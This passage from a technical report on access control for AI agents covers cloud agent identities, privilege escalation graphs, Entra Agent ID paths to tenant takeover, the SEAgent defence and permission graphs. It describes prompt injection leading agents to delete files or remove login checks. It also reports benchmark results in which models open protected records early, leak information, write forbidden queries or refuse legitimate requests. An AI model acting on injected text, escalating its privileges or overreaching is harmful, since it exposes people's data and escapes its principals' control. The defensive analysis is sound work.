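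No condition key records which text led the agent to act. If text in Cy's issue leads the agent to delete a file during Ana's task, the request still has the right account and role and, if the company has adopted user-specific sessions, the right user. An external ID works because the firm knows which customer it is serving and sets the value itself, but the software around an agent doesn't identify whether a particular deletion came from Ana's instructions or Cy's issue.

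### Google Cloud's agent identities

Google Cloud lists agents as a separate type of principal. It gives each agent on its supported platforms an identity tied to the resource that hosts the agent. Other principals can't impersonate this identity, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it. The agent authenticates with a certificate that lasts 24 hours. A principal access boundary can limit which resources the agent may reach, regardless of its other permissions.

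This improves attribution and makes stolen credentials less useful, but the mismatch between requester and agent remains. Google's documentation lists user-delegated authority for external tools such as GitHub and Jira, and the agent's own identity for Google Cloud services. If web-app-builds were on Google Cloud and the agent used its own identity, Ben could presumably have it delete a file there too. When an agent acts on authority delegated by a user, the logs show both identities.

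Because the identity is tied to the host resource, a replacement agent gets a new identity even if its name and code are the same, and an administrator has to grant its permissions again. This is inconvenient, but it prevents the new agent from silently inheriting access that somebody approved for the old one. The old grants stay in the policies, inactive, until someone removes them.

AWS is moving in the same direction. At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, it previewed "IAM for agents". KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* says the feature gives each agent an identity. A separate identity would make it easier to write a policy for one agent and to find its actions in the logs. To stop Ben's deletion, AWS would still have to check Ben's permissions as well as the agent's.

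## Privilege escalation through roles, credentials and identity objects

Even if AWS checked Ben's permissions along with the agent's, it would check one request at a time, and some requests change which later requests are allowed. An agent that can reset an account's password, for example, can then use that account's permissions. An administrator who reads only the list of an agent's permissions can therefore underestimate what the agent can do.

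### From listed permissions to reachable ones

Suppose the company wants its agent to test new versions of web-app in cloud functions, which are small programs that a cloud provider runs on request. Each function runs under a role. Assigning that role is called role passing, and AWS has a separate permission for it. The company lets the agent create functions and pass them an existing role called deploy, which is used to publish the website. The deploy role can also assume a role called finance-export through role chaining, because a monthly job once needed both.

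| Step | Role in use | How the agent gets it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | agent | the company assigned it | create functions, pass deploy |
| 1 | deploy | the agent creates a function that runs as deploy | publish the website, assume finance-export |
| 2 | finance-export | the function assumes it | read salary files |

The agent can now read salaries, although no policy that names the agent mentions them. A session policy that allows the agent to create the function doesn't limit what the function can do, because the function runs in its own session.

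To find such paths, an analyst can draw a graph in which every principal is a point and an arrow from x to y means that x can act with y's permissions. Let Reach(a) contain the agent a and every principal that the analyst can get to from a by following arrows. The permissions the agent can reach are then

P\*(a) = the union of P(y) over all y in Reach(a)

This set is a closure, meaning following more arrows adds nothing to it. In the example, Reach(a) is {agent, deploy, finance-export}, but the agent's listed permissions, P(a), cover only the first.

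One arrow can depend on several permissions. The agent needs both the right to create functions and the right to pass the deploy role, so removing either right deletes the arrow. Other steps, such as creating a principal or editing a policy, change the graph, so the analyst has to redraw it and search again until nothing new appears.

The intersection rule helps only with the first step. If Ben may not pass the deploy role, the agent can't pass it for him. If he may, nothing checks the function's later actions against his permissions. In that case, though, Ben could already have reached the salary files without the agent.

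### Why no general test exists

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system in their model, whether a subject can ever acquire a particular right to an object. They called this question the safety problem. Each system in the model has a table of subjects and objects with rights in its cells, and a set of commands that change the table when certain rights are present.

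*The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines the proof for students. The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Rights in the table represent the contents of the machine's memory, and commands represent its steps. Someone acquires the forbidden right only if the machine reaches a certain state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so none can decide safety for every protection system.

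The imitation needs unlimited memory, which the system provides by creating new subjects and objects. If it couldn't create them, the table would have a fixed size and a finite number of possible states, so a program could in principle check them all. Some systems are much easier to analyze. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one in the same year that can be analyzed in time proportional to its size.

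The 1976 result therefore rules out a universal checker but not an analysis of one company's records. The analyst can assume that an attacker never loses a permission once gained, and can treat all the identities an attacker might create from one template as a single identity. Under these assumptions, the search only adds permissions and must eventually stop. It produces some false alarms, because a path may depend on two permissions that nobody holds at the same time. It can also miss paths if the platform doesn't behave as its documentation describes, as happened with Microsoft's identities for agents.

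### Entra Agent ID

Microsoft Entra ID is a directory of an organization's users, groups and applications. Each organization has its own copy, called a tenant. Entra Agent ID extends the directory with four kinds of object for agents, which Bertram (2026), in *Entra Agent IDs*, sets out as follows:

| Object | Purpose | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | template for a kind of agent | holds the credentials for every agent made from it |
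| Blueprint principal | represents the blueprint in one tenant and creates agent identities there | none of its own |
| Agent identity | the account an agent acts under | none of its own |
| Agent user | optional user account, for example for a mailbox | none of its own |

When an agent signs in, its software presents the blueprint's credential and asks for a token for one particular agent identity. It then exchanges this token for another that carries the identity's permissions. The blueprint holds the credentials and the agent identity holds the permissions (Compass Security, 2026), so the graph has an arrow from each blueprint to all of its agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) puts the limit at 250 agent identities per blueprint in each tenant, whereas an ordinary application has one identity per tenant. An advantage of this design is that nobody can take over a single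 agent by attaching a credential to it directly.

Microsoft also lets a blueprint declare which permissions its agents may inherit, and an administrator then grants them once, on the blueprint principal. Compass Security found that these inherited permissions don't appear in a list of an agent identity's own permissions. To work out what the agent can do, an administrator has to combine the blueprint's settings with the blueprint principal's grants. Compass Security's free tool, EntraFalcon, does this automatically.

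### Four paths to Global Administrator

Microsoft doesn't let agents hold the Global Administrator role, which gives control of an entire tenant. Bertram describes four paths that still lead from an agent to control of the tenant, each depending on a different relation between identities.

The first path depends on the blueprint's authority to authenticate its agents. In its second post, Datadog Security Labs demonstrated this with the tenants of a parent company and its subsidiary. The parent's blueprint looked harmless in the parent's own tenant because it had no agents there, but the subsidiary had used it to create an agent that issued temporary passes to employees who were locked out of their accounts. Anyone who could add a credential to the blueprint could act as that agent, issue a pass for an administrator's account and take over the subsidiary's tenant. No check failed, because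 the subsidiary had in effect trusted whoever controlled the parent's blueprint. Removing this path would require changing the design. Datadog Security Labs advises companies to make their own blueprint where they can, instead of using a third party's.

The second path depends on ownership, because the owner of a service principal can add a credential to it and then act as it. Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role to manage only objects related to agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* showed that people with this role could make themselves owners of any service principal in the tenant. Agent identities are a type of service principal, and Silverfort thinks the check on ownership changes didn't distinguish them from other types. Silverfort reported the flaw on March 1, 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by April 9. Attempts to take ownership this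 way now produce a "Forbidden" error, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The fix doesn't change who owns blueprints. Microsoft automatically makes whoever creates a blueprint its owner. Microsoft's setup guide requires the Agent ID Administrator role for adding a secret, but Microsoft explains elsewhere that owners can manage credentials, and Compass Security confirmed this in tests. Suppose Ben creates a blueprint for a harmless agent, and a year later an administrator gives that agent access to salary data. Ben can then add a credential and read the data as the agent, although nobody has changed his permissions.

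The third path uses permissions that let an agent gain other permissions. Microsoft blocks agents from many directory roles and from high-risk permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change the directory. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions, across 79 services, to an agent identity. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six that Compass Security considers dangerous. One of the six lets its holder assign directory roles, so an agent that can't hold the Global Administrator role could still assign it. Entra also blocks Application.ReadWrite.All but allows Application.ReadUpdate.All, which also lets its holder add credentials to applications.

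Directory roles have a similar gap. Microsoft's list of roles that agents may hold includes AI Administrator, which Compass Security found can add credentials to blueprints. An agent with this role could presumably act as any other agent whose blueprint is in the tenant. A block list works only if it includes every permission that can be used to gain a blocked one. Microsoft says its lists will change, but Bertram was still describing the gap in November 2026.

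The fourth path runs through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which has separate roles for resources such as servers and databases. Compass Security found no restrictions on which of these roles an agent could hold, and it was able to assign Owner. This resembles role passing, because someone who controls a server can run programs on it that use the server's own identity, which may have power over the directory. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) notes that different teams may review the settings that form a path, and each setting may look acceptable alone. SpecterOps sells software for finding such paths, but the function example shows the same problem. Microsoft recommends giving an agent a narrow role on a specific resource, such as read access to one store of keys.

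Microsoft may also have closed a route related to the first path. According to its earlier documentation, every blueprint principal automatically received the right to create agent identities, and the only way to revoke that right was to disable or remove the principal. In one of Compass Security's tests, an administrator approved a stranger's blueprint, and the stranger could then create new agents in that tenant with inherited permissions. Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation*, reports that administrators would have to grant the right explicitly from November 4, with the rollout ending later that month. However, Nair relies on unnamed reports, and Bertram, writing a day after the change was due, still described the right as irrevocable. Even if the change took effect, a blueprint's credential would still give access to existing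 agents.

Nair describes a second change on the same date with the opposite effect. People who aren't administrators can now register blueprints unless an administrator turns this off. This would put more employees in Ben's position, owning a blueprint whose agents may later become powerful.

### SEAgent

The Entra paths all concern permissions that an identity can acquire. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define escalation much more broadly, as any action outside the smallest set needed to fulfill a user's request, even if the agent has permission to take it. Under this definition, it is an escalation when Cy's text leads the agent to remove a login check during Ana's bug fix, although the agent has permission to write in web-app. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can usually specify the smallest set of actions in advance.

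They identify five kinds of attack:

- A malicious user gives the agent harmful instructions directly.
- The instructions arrive in a tool's output, such as the text of an issue.
- They arrive in documents that the agent retrieves from a database an attacker has contaminated.
- One agent persuades another, with more authority, to act for it.
- An untrusted agent from a third party misuses its own tools.

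SEAgent, their defense, is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system sets rules that individual programs can't override. It doesn't calculate T. Instead, it tracks where information has come from and restricts what the agent can do after receiving it:

1. A language model proposes labels for every tool, agent and database, and a person corrects them. A tool's labels cover what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trusted or private.
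2. While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of the information passing between users, agents, tools and databases.
3. Before each tool call, software outside the model compares this graph with a list of policies. One policy blocks sensitive writes after an agent has read unfiltered material from an external tool.
4. A matching policy can block the call, ask the user or allow it. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call.

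The policy in step 3, like any strict rule about provenance, would probably block Ana's bug fix along with Cy's sabotage. The company could relabel the tool that reads issues or add an exception, but either change would let Cy's text through again.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8% of the time against IsolateGPT, which isolates tools from one another, and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues also extended InjecAgent, another benchmark of injection attacks, to include contaminated databases. Depending on the kind of harm, these attacks succeeded 50% to 80% of the time against the unprotected agent, up to 55% of the time against IsolateGPT, and never against SEAgent.

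There is less evidence on the other kinds of attack. Ji and colleagues tested untrusted agents and agents that misuse a stronger agent only in a case study. In it, a search agent got a smart-lock agent to open a front door. For malicious users, they rely on the argument that SEAgent keeps each user's history separate. A larger test with several agents measured speed and task success, but it used simulated tools and left the policies off.

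SEAgent's effect on ordinary work is also less certain than its security results. On API-Bank's 214 tasks and 52 tools, it raised only two false alarms, both after the agent consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit most of its articles, so this would reopen the attack path that the policy closes. In a version of the test with SEAgent's memory component, correctness fell from 74% to 50% on tasks with two tools, but rose from 76% to 78% on tasks with one tool and from 67% to 78% on tasks with three or more. The main evaluation gives no figure for ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, where a policy against writing after reading outside material would matter most.

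SEAgent's design is also limited because labels stay fixed while the agent runs, so a source that becomes unsafe keeps its old label. The design further assumes that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them to.

### Old faults and new ones

A person with the right role or ownership can follow any of the four Entra paths without a language model, and the underlying relations existed before Microsoft built identities for agents. Datadog Security Labs compares the first path to the Midnight Blizzard incident, in which attackers used a compromised application in one tenant to gain privileges in another. Silverfort describes taking over service principals through ownership as a well-known attack. Entra Agent ID mainly increases the scale, because one credential can now give access to hundreds of identities with different permissions. It also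 added new roles and object types, whose limits Microsoft had to define correctly.

SEAgent wouldn't stop any of these attacks if the attacker used a stolen or added credential, because the attacker would sign in without using the agent's software. Zhou and Zhang note that monitors of this kind enforce their rules only on events they can observe. The same limit applies to the function that runs as deploy. SEAgent could block the call that creates the function but wouldn't see what the function did afterwards. Conversely, better block lists in Entra wouldn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs for its work.

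The two kinds of fault are most dangerous together. A nightly backup job might hold the right to pass deploy for years without using it, because nothing in its code does. An agent with the same right might use it because Cy wrote text suggesting it. In the graph, prompt injection adds an arrow to the agent from everyone who can write text that it reads. The permissions table allows Cy only to open issues, but through this arrow he might reach everything in P\*(a), including the salary files.

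Cy's arrow doesn't work every time, but nobody has a reliable way to delete it. The company can delete the arrow from the agent to deploy by changing one policy, for instance by giving test functions a role that can't publish anything or assume other roles. It should do this even if the agent has never misused deploy. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend that people testing agents count the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as those they observe.

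## Group membership and relationship graphs

Analysts looking for escalation paths draw a graph to see what access a company's separate permissions give in combination. Relationship-based access control stores the permissions themselves as a graph. For each request, the system searches the graph for a chain of relations, such as "member of", "viewer" and "parent folder". This is attractive for agents because adding Ben to a group could change what an agent may do for him without anyone editing a rule about agents, but it works only if the graph shows whom the agent is working for.

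### How a check follows relations

The best-known system of this kind is Zanzibar, which Google uses for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and many other services. It stores permissions as short records called relation tuples, which Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, write in the form object#relation@user. Suppose the company puts Ana in a group called leads and shares the payroll folder with that group. In slightly simplified notation, the tuples would be:

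| Tuple | Meaning |
|---|---|
| group:leads#member@ana | Ana is a member of leads |
| folder:payroll#viewer@group:leads#member | members of leads may view payroll |
| doc:salaries#parent@folder:payroll | the salaries document is in payroll |

Each application also sets general rules, so that nobody has to store a tuple for every case. For example, the viewers of a document might include its editors and everyone who may view its parent folder. To decide whether Ana may view the salaries document, Zanzibar works backwards from the document:

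1. It looks for a tuple that makes Ana a viewer of the document and finds none.
2. It applies the rule about parent folders, so the question becomes whether Ana may view payroll.
3. It finds that the viewers of payroll include the members of leads, so the question becomes whether Ana is a member.
4. It finds the tuple for her membership and allows the request.

A check for Ben fails at the last step, and no other chain leads to him. For a user u and a set of users s, such as "viewers of payroll", the procedure is

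check(u, s) = u is in s directly, or s includes another set s′ for which check(u, s′) is true

Rules can also intersect two sets or exclude one set from another. Following links one at a time is slow when groups are deeply nested, so for those cases Zanzibar keeps an index of each group's subgroups at every level. It can then check membership by comparing two sets.

Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar held more than two trillion tuples and served over ten million queries per second. During one week in December 2018, the median time for an ordinary check peaked at about 3 milliseconds, and the slowest one in a thousand took 93 milliseconds or more. These figures suggest that it would be practical for a company to check permissions for every document an agent opens.

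OpenFGA follows Zanzibar's design. An administrator writes the rule about parent folders as "viewer from parent". The administrator can also attach a condition to a tuple, such as an expiry time, and OpenFGA ignores the tuple in any check where the condition fails.

### What the graph lacks for agents

The company could add its agent to the leads group, as it would an employee. The agent could then read the salaries document for anyone who asked, including Ben. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) attributes gaps like this to the fact that Google designed Zanzibar for people and static resources. Zanzibar's model has no built-in way to represent one agent acting on behalf of another, or to handle rights that change partway through a long task.

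*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* similarly distinguishes stable structures such as group memberships and shared folders, which suit Zanzibar, from delegation chains, which form while the agent works. It proposes using the graph for each principal's basic permissions and a separate component to combine those permissions along the chain. Ibrahim and Li put the delegations into the graph instead.

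### Ibrahim and Li's overlay

One design, called an overlay, adds three types of object to an existing OpenFGA model. An agent is a principal distinct from any user. A session represents one running instance of an agent. A scope is a part of the organization, such as a department or project, and a session in one scope also counts in every scope beneath it. A new relation called "delegatee" connects a user to an agent, or one agent to another, and can carry conditions.

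For a permission r (such as "view") on a resource o, the overlay computes two sets:

A(o) = agents with an active session in the scope of o, or in a scope above it

D(r, o) = agents connected by a chain of delegations to a human who holds r on o

It then extends the original permission:

new r(o) = old r(o) ∪ (A(o) ∩ D(r, o))

The old rule is unchanged, and only the part in brackets covers agents. Because agents are a separate type, this part can't grant or remove any person's permissions. Ibrahim and Li prove this as a lemma, and because it holds, the design truly reuses the existing rules.

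Suppose Ana delegates to the agent for an hour, and the agent starts a session in the scope that contains payroll. The agent is now in both sets, so it may view the folder. When the hour ends, the condition on Ana's delegation fails, the agent drops out of D, and its next access check fails. The agent would also lose access if someone removed Ana from leads.

Ibrahim and Li give the example of a coding assistant made of several agents. A planner receives authority from a developer, Alice, and delegates parts of it to an agent that reads documents and another that changes code. Malicious instructions in a design document may affect the reading agent's reasoning but can't add to its permissions. However, the published model uses the same delegatee relation for viewing and editing. If Alice may edit a repository, the reading agent can edit it too unless someone has written a suitable condition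 or put the repository in a different scope. Ibrahim and Li leave it to the policy designer to decide exactly how to narrow authority.

### The theorem and the benchmark

Under the soundness theorem, the overlay lets an agent use a permission on a resource only if some human holds that permission under the original rules, a valid chain of delegations connects that human to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a suitable scope.

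The proof starts from the old set, which contains no agents, so an agent must instead be in both A and D. Membership in A establishes the session, while membership in D establishes the human and the chain, which the proof extends up through parent folders one level at a time. The theorem assumes that the company has set up the overlay correctly. In particular, the rule that selects the delegating humans must not be broader than the permission.

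A template in the appendix seems to break this assumption. For each permission, it combines the delegates of viewers, editors and owners. Copied literally for "edit", it would let an agent edit a document on behalf of a person who is only allowed to view it. The formula in the main text avoids this error, so it is the better one to implement.

To measure the cost, Ibrahim and Li built synthetic models of Google Drive and Slack and ran each with and without the overlay. The largest cases were:

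| | Drive model | Slack model |
|---|---|---|
| Users and agents | 1,000 and 500 | 1,200 and 300 |
| Relations, with the overlay | about 786,000 | about 387,000 |
| Median check without the overlay | 5.3 ms | 3.7 ms |
| Median check with the overlay | 6.8 ms | 4.5 ms |
| Mean check time compared with the baseline | 2.2 times | 2.16 times |

The means rose much more than the medians, so a minority of checks must have become a lot slower. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge this but don't report how slow the worst ones were. Part of the slowdown may come from a difference in workload, because a fifth of the operations in the overlay runs added new delegations and sessions, while the baseline runs contained only checks. Still, an agent often waits seconds for its language model, so a few extra milliseconds per check are a poor reason to reject the design.

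### When Ana and Ben delegate to the same agent

The theorem guarantees that some human with access delegated to the agent. It doesn't guarantee that this human made the present request. Suppose Ana and Ben have both delegated to the company's agent, and each has a session running in a scope that covers the whole company. Ben asks what his colleagues earn, and the agent tries to open payroll. OpenFGA receives the question "may this agent view payroll?" and looks for evidence:

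| What the theorem requires | What satisfies it |
|---|---|
| A human who may view payroll | Ana |
| A chain of delegations from that human to the agent | Ana's delegation |
| An active session of the agent in a suitable scope | Ana's session or Ben's |

The check succeeds, and Ben gets his answer. This is consistent with the theorem, because Ana is the human it guarantees. But the case still meets Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy, as it did when the agent used a service account.

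The rules in the appendix match the main text on this point. The rule for D pools the delegates of every human who holds the permission, and the next rule intersects that pool with the agents in scope. Ibrahim and Li describe a session as an agent acting under a specific delegation, but a session's only link to a principal is a relation called "actor", which names the agent and doesn't record the delegation or the requester.

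Smaller scopes wouldn't fix this. Even if the company put payroll in a finance scope and kept Ben's sessions in engineering, the check would pass whenever the agent had any active session in finance. Ben could therefore get salary data through the agent whenever Ana had a finance session running. Nobody would choose this as a policy, and a tester could easily miss it.

Withdrawing a delegation is unreliable for the same reason. If another member of the leads group has also delegated to the agent, the agent can still open payroll after Ana withdraws her delegation. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that deliberately works this way, keeping a shared agent accessible while at least one independent chain of authorization remains. That rule is sensible for deciding whether the agent should keep running, but not whether it may read payroll for Ana.

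The smallest fix is to add conditions, which the overlay already allows on delegations. Each person's delegation would count only when that person is the current requester. Software outside the model would supply the requester's name with each check. When Ben asks about salaries, Ana's delegation would not count, and his own would not grant access because he may not view payroll. The tuples that place sessions in scopes need the same condition, or Ben's task could still use the scope of Ana's session.

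A more thorough repair would record the requester in each session and check the session instead of the agent. For a session s, the system would allow permission r on resource o only if

requester(s) ∈ old r(o), requester(s) has delegated to the agent in s, and s is in the scope of o

The theorem would then apply to a particular person, rather than guarantee only that some suitable person exists. This applies the intersection rule inside the graph, and GitLab does something similar by putting the user's ID number in the agent's token. The company could also give each employee a separate agent identity with only one delegator, but it would then have many more identities to manage.

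The condition is the easiest to add for a company that already uses the overlay. It must reject any check without a requester's name, and the model must never supply that name, because text from Cy could cause it to give Ana's name.

### Searching documents for the person who asked

Ben would probably ask his question without naming a folder. Many workplace assistants search the company's documents and add the best-matching passages to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The program that builds the search index is a deputy that has to read all the company's files. If the search uses that program's access rights or the agent's, instead of Ben's, Ben can find the salaries document by asking an ordinary question.

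The search software should therefore remove passages that Ben can't read before the model receives them. It can search first and then check each result against the permission graph. Pang and colleagues say that a search often needs tens to hundreds of checks, which is one reason they worked to speed up Zanzibar's slowest responses as well as its typical ones. But the twenty best matches for "salary" may all be in payroll. Unless the software went back for more results, Ben would then get nothing, even if the twenty-first match was a page on pay bands that he may read.

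The index can also store the groups that may read each passage, so that the search considers only passages open to Ben's groups. Google's applications build and update such indexes using Zanzibar's Expand operation, which returns all the users and groups with access to an object, and its Watch operation, which reports changes. Storing the groups in the index makes the search faster and lets it find the page on pay bands, but the index now contains a copy of the permissions that can go out of date.

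The sensible design uses the index to narrow the search to passages Ben can probably read, then runs a live check on the few that remain to decide which ones he may see. If the index is outdated, Ben may miss a document for a while, but he can't see one he has lost the right to read.

This protects Ben's colleagues only as well as the group rights do. If someone mistakenly shares a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, every check will correctly allow Ben to see it.

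### Stale rights

Even a live check can use old records, because Zanzibar keeps copies of its data around the world. Pang and colleagues call one consequence the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Ana removes Ben's access to payroll, then tells the agent to add next year's salaries to a payroll document. If a later check uses permissions from before the removal, Ben can read the salaries even though the agent added them after he lost access.

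Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp. When an application saves new content, it requests a zookie from Zanzibar and stores it with the content. The application sends the zookie with every later check of that content, and Zanzibar must use permission records at least as recent as the timestamp. For older content, Zanzibar can use a nearby copy of the records that may be slightly out of date. Only about 1% of the checks Google measured had zookies less than ten seconds old, so most checks stayed fast.

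An agent that writes documents should follow the same procedure as any other application. A company's own search index may lack the protection this procedure provides. If the index copies group memberships once a night, a user removed from a group keeps their old access until the next copy. Updating the index immediately takes work, since Pang and colleagues found that changing a single tuple could produce tens of thousands of changes in their index of nested groups. They combine a periodic rebuild with a live record of everything that has changed since. For a smaller company, it is simpler to check permissions on the final passages the search returns.

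Neither zookies nor live checks control the agent's use of what it has already read. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can remain available after access to its source ends. The agent might summarize payroll for Ana on Monday and save the summary in its memory. If she leaves the leads group on Tuesday and asks again on Wednesday, the agent can answer from memory without opening the folder, so no check takes place. The company could store the source of each saved item and check the requester's access to that source before the agent uses the item.

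Memory shared by several people has already caused this kind of trouble. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes assistants that stored information from one person and made it available in another person's later conversation. Deleting or restricting the information didn't always work consistently across users.

### Answering in front of other people

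So far, only the requester has seen the answer. Suppose Ana asks the agent about salary costs in a chat channel that Ben can also read. Ana is allowed to view payroll, so an agent that checks only the requester's access will open it and post the figures. Ben can then read them whether or not he is allowed to view payroll. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives nearly the same example, in which a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a channel.

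For a channel with members m₁ to mₙ, the agent could limit itself to information that all of them may read:

P(m₁) ∩ P(m₂) ∩ … ∩ P(mₙ)

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that agents have no standard way to do this. OAuth is designed for a program that acts for one person. Fine-grained authorization systems can express the rule, but someone has to connect the chat system to the permission graph.

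The number of checks also grows quickly. Checking each of 200 members against 50 candidate passages requires 10,000 checks for a single answer. Comparing groups would take far fewer. If the company lets only members of the leads group join a channel, the agent needs to check only what that group may read. This also covers people who join later and read the history, whom a check of today's members would miss. A public issue in web-app is an extreme case because anyone on the internet can read it. When the agent posts there, it should use only information that Cy could already see.

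The shared limit will sometimes be too strict. Ana may have good reason to tell the channel the total salary budget, even though its other members can't open the folder. The agent could send her the answer privately and let her decide whether to post it. Letting the agent decide based on what seems appropriate would be a mistake.

The evidence on models' ability to withhold information appropriately is discouraging. *CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on workplace tasks in which they had to pass on some information and withhold the rest. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, though newer models have since overtaken both models. In spoken conversation, agents must also tell people apart. *MSI-Bench* (2026) tests whether voice assistants can keep a fact from one listener while carrying out a permitted task, and whether they refuse a speaker who asks for something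 that another person controls.

### Can models apply the rules themselves?

A company could skip the graph and put its access rules in the model's instructions. OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark, tested this with synthetic organizations in which employees hold several permissions at once. According to Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled in this test when several rules interacted. They object that such tests usually describe permissions in short text labels instead of rules a system could enforce.

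Klisura and colleagues used databases instead, where a program can determine exactly which tables and columns a query touches. They compared a single model that both decided whether to answer and gave the answer with a pair in which one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. They scored refusals on F1, which penalizes both missed and mistaken refusals and has a maximum of 1. Without worked examples in the prompt, the separate check helped all four models they tried, for example raising GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.70 to 0.85 on one set of databases. Longer and more complex policies made every approach less reliable.

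*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) reports a similar test with 21,502 combinations of question and role. Giving a model the policy did not reliably stop it from writing forbidden queries. Some models correctly concluded that the role lacked access and then wrote the query anyway. Fei and Yang recommend leaving enforcement to the database and using the model's judgment to avoid pointless attempts. In both studies, ordinary software determined the correct decision for each question, so a company that can run such software on the model's queries has little reason to rely on the model's judgment.

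But software that checks columns has limits too. Fei and Yang note that someone who isn't allowed to see salaries might still work them out from hourly wages and hours worked.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), the newest test, gave agents using current models broad access to simulated company systems and asked them to judge whether the requester was entitled to the result. Each of the 100 tasks has two versions with essentially the same request, but the company's records permit it in only one. For example, an agent asked to pay a new supplier should find the payment policy, check whether someone has verified the supplier, and only then open the confidential bank details. To pass, an agent has to complete the permitted version and do nothing forbidden in the other.

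The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the tasks. The two leaders had almost the same score but failed in opposite ways:

| | GPT 6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| 42 tasks with restrictions on reading | 72.2% | 10.3% |
| 58 other tasks | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Permitted requests completed | 66.8% | 91.7% |

Gemini 4 Neon never took a forbidden action such as making a payment, but it often opened protected records before finding out whether it was allowed to. GPT 6.2 Astra was more careful and refused many legitimate requests. Across all the models, 78.3% of violations were premature reads, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already found the relevant facts. The exact scores depend on the tasks, which Zhao and Lin selected partly by using trial runs of models.

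Zhao and Lin gave four models a checklist of what to verify, but not the results of those checks, in a separate set of tasks fixed in advance. On the 12 tasks with restrictions on reading, the models' success rates rose from between 31% and 86% to at least 97%. The models could apply the rules once they knew which ones mattered. But somebody has to write the checklist, and anyone who knows that an agent must verify a supplier before opening its bank details could have the system enforce that order instead.

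The company doesn't need the model's judgment for Ben's salary question, since a permission check under his name would refuse the read even if the agent attempted it. The supplier case is harder because most companies record supplier verification in a business system rather than in their permission graph. They could copy it into the graph as a relation, or have the enforcement point look it up as a condition. Where neither is practical, the agent's judgment is the only check, so a person should approve the payment.

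## Carrying a user's authority across services and chains of agents

A permission graph can block Ben's salary question only if it covers payroll and receives Ben's name. Companies often keep payroll, chat or customer records with outside services that have their own accounts and access rules. When a task reaches one of these services, the agent must present evidence, usually an OAuth token, of whom it is working for and how much of that person's authority it may use.

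### Tokens and scopes

Suppose the company moves its shared folders, including payroll, to an outside file service. Ben can let the agent use the service for him as follows:

1. The agent's software sends Ben to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens for the file service, with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a label for a kind of access, such as "files:read".
2. Ben logs in and approves the list.
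3. The authorization server gives the agent's software an access token with those scopes.
4. The software attaches the token to every request, and the file service checks it each time.

The scope "files:read" limits the application to reading files for Ben. It doesn't specify which files Ben may read. He can approve the scope even if he has no access to payroll, so the file service still has to check his permissions when the agent requests a folder. A service that accepted the scope alone would let Ben read payroll by clicking "approve". In the formula P(u) ∩ P(a) ∩ S, the scope belongs in S, and P(u) has to come from the service's own records. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, divides the work the same way. The authorization server establishes who is asking and what they were granted, and the receiving service decides whether its own policy allows the call.

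The mistake is easiest to make when a scope's name sounds like a permission, as with "payroll:read". The authorization server could refuse this scope to anyone outside the leads group, but the company would then have to maintain a second list of payroll readers.

Scopes can also accumulate during a task. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current rules for MCP, states that a server that refuses a request because the token lacks a scope should name the scopes the request needs. The agent's software then asks for a new token with those scopes and all those it requested earlier, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent that had to write one file at the start may therefore still be able to write when it reads Cy's issue an hour later. Starting each task with a fresh token limits this accumulation.

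### Exchanging one token for another

A task often needs a second service, for which the first token is no use. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to trade one token for another. The request contains a subject token, which identifies the person the work is for, and may contain an actor token, which identifies the party doing it. It can also name the target service and the scopes. If the authorization server agrees, it issues a new token. For the agent working in web-app on Ben's behalf, a simplified version would be:

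```
{
  "sub":   "ben",
  "act":   { "sub": "company-agent" },
  "aud":   "web-app",
  "scope": "write",
  "exp":   "10:30"
}
```

The subject ("sub") is Ben, and the actor ("act") is the agent. The audience ("aud") is the service that should accept the token, and "exp" is when the token expires. The issuer normally signs the token, so the agent can't replace Ben's name with Ana's. GitLab's combined token carries the same two identities in its own format. A service that receives both identities can look them up and apply the intersection rule, although the standard doesn't require it to.

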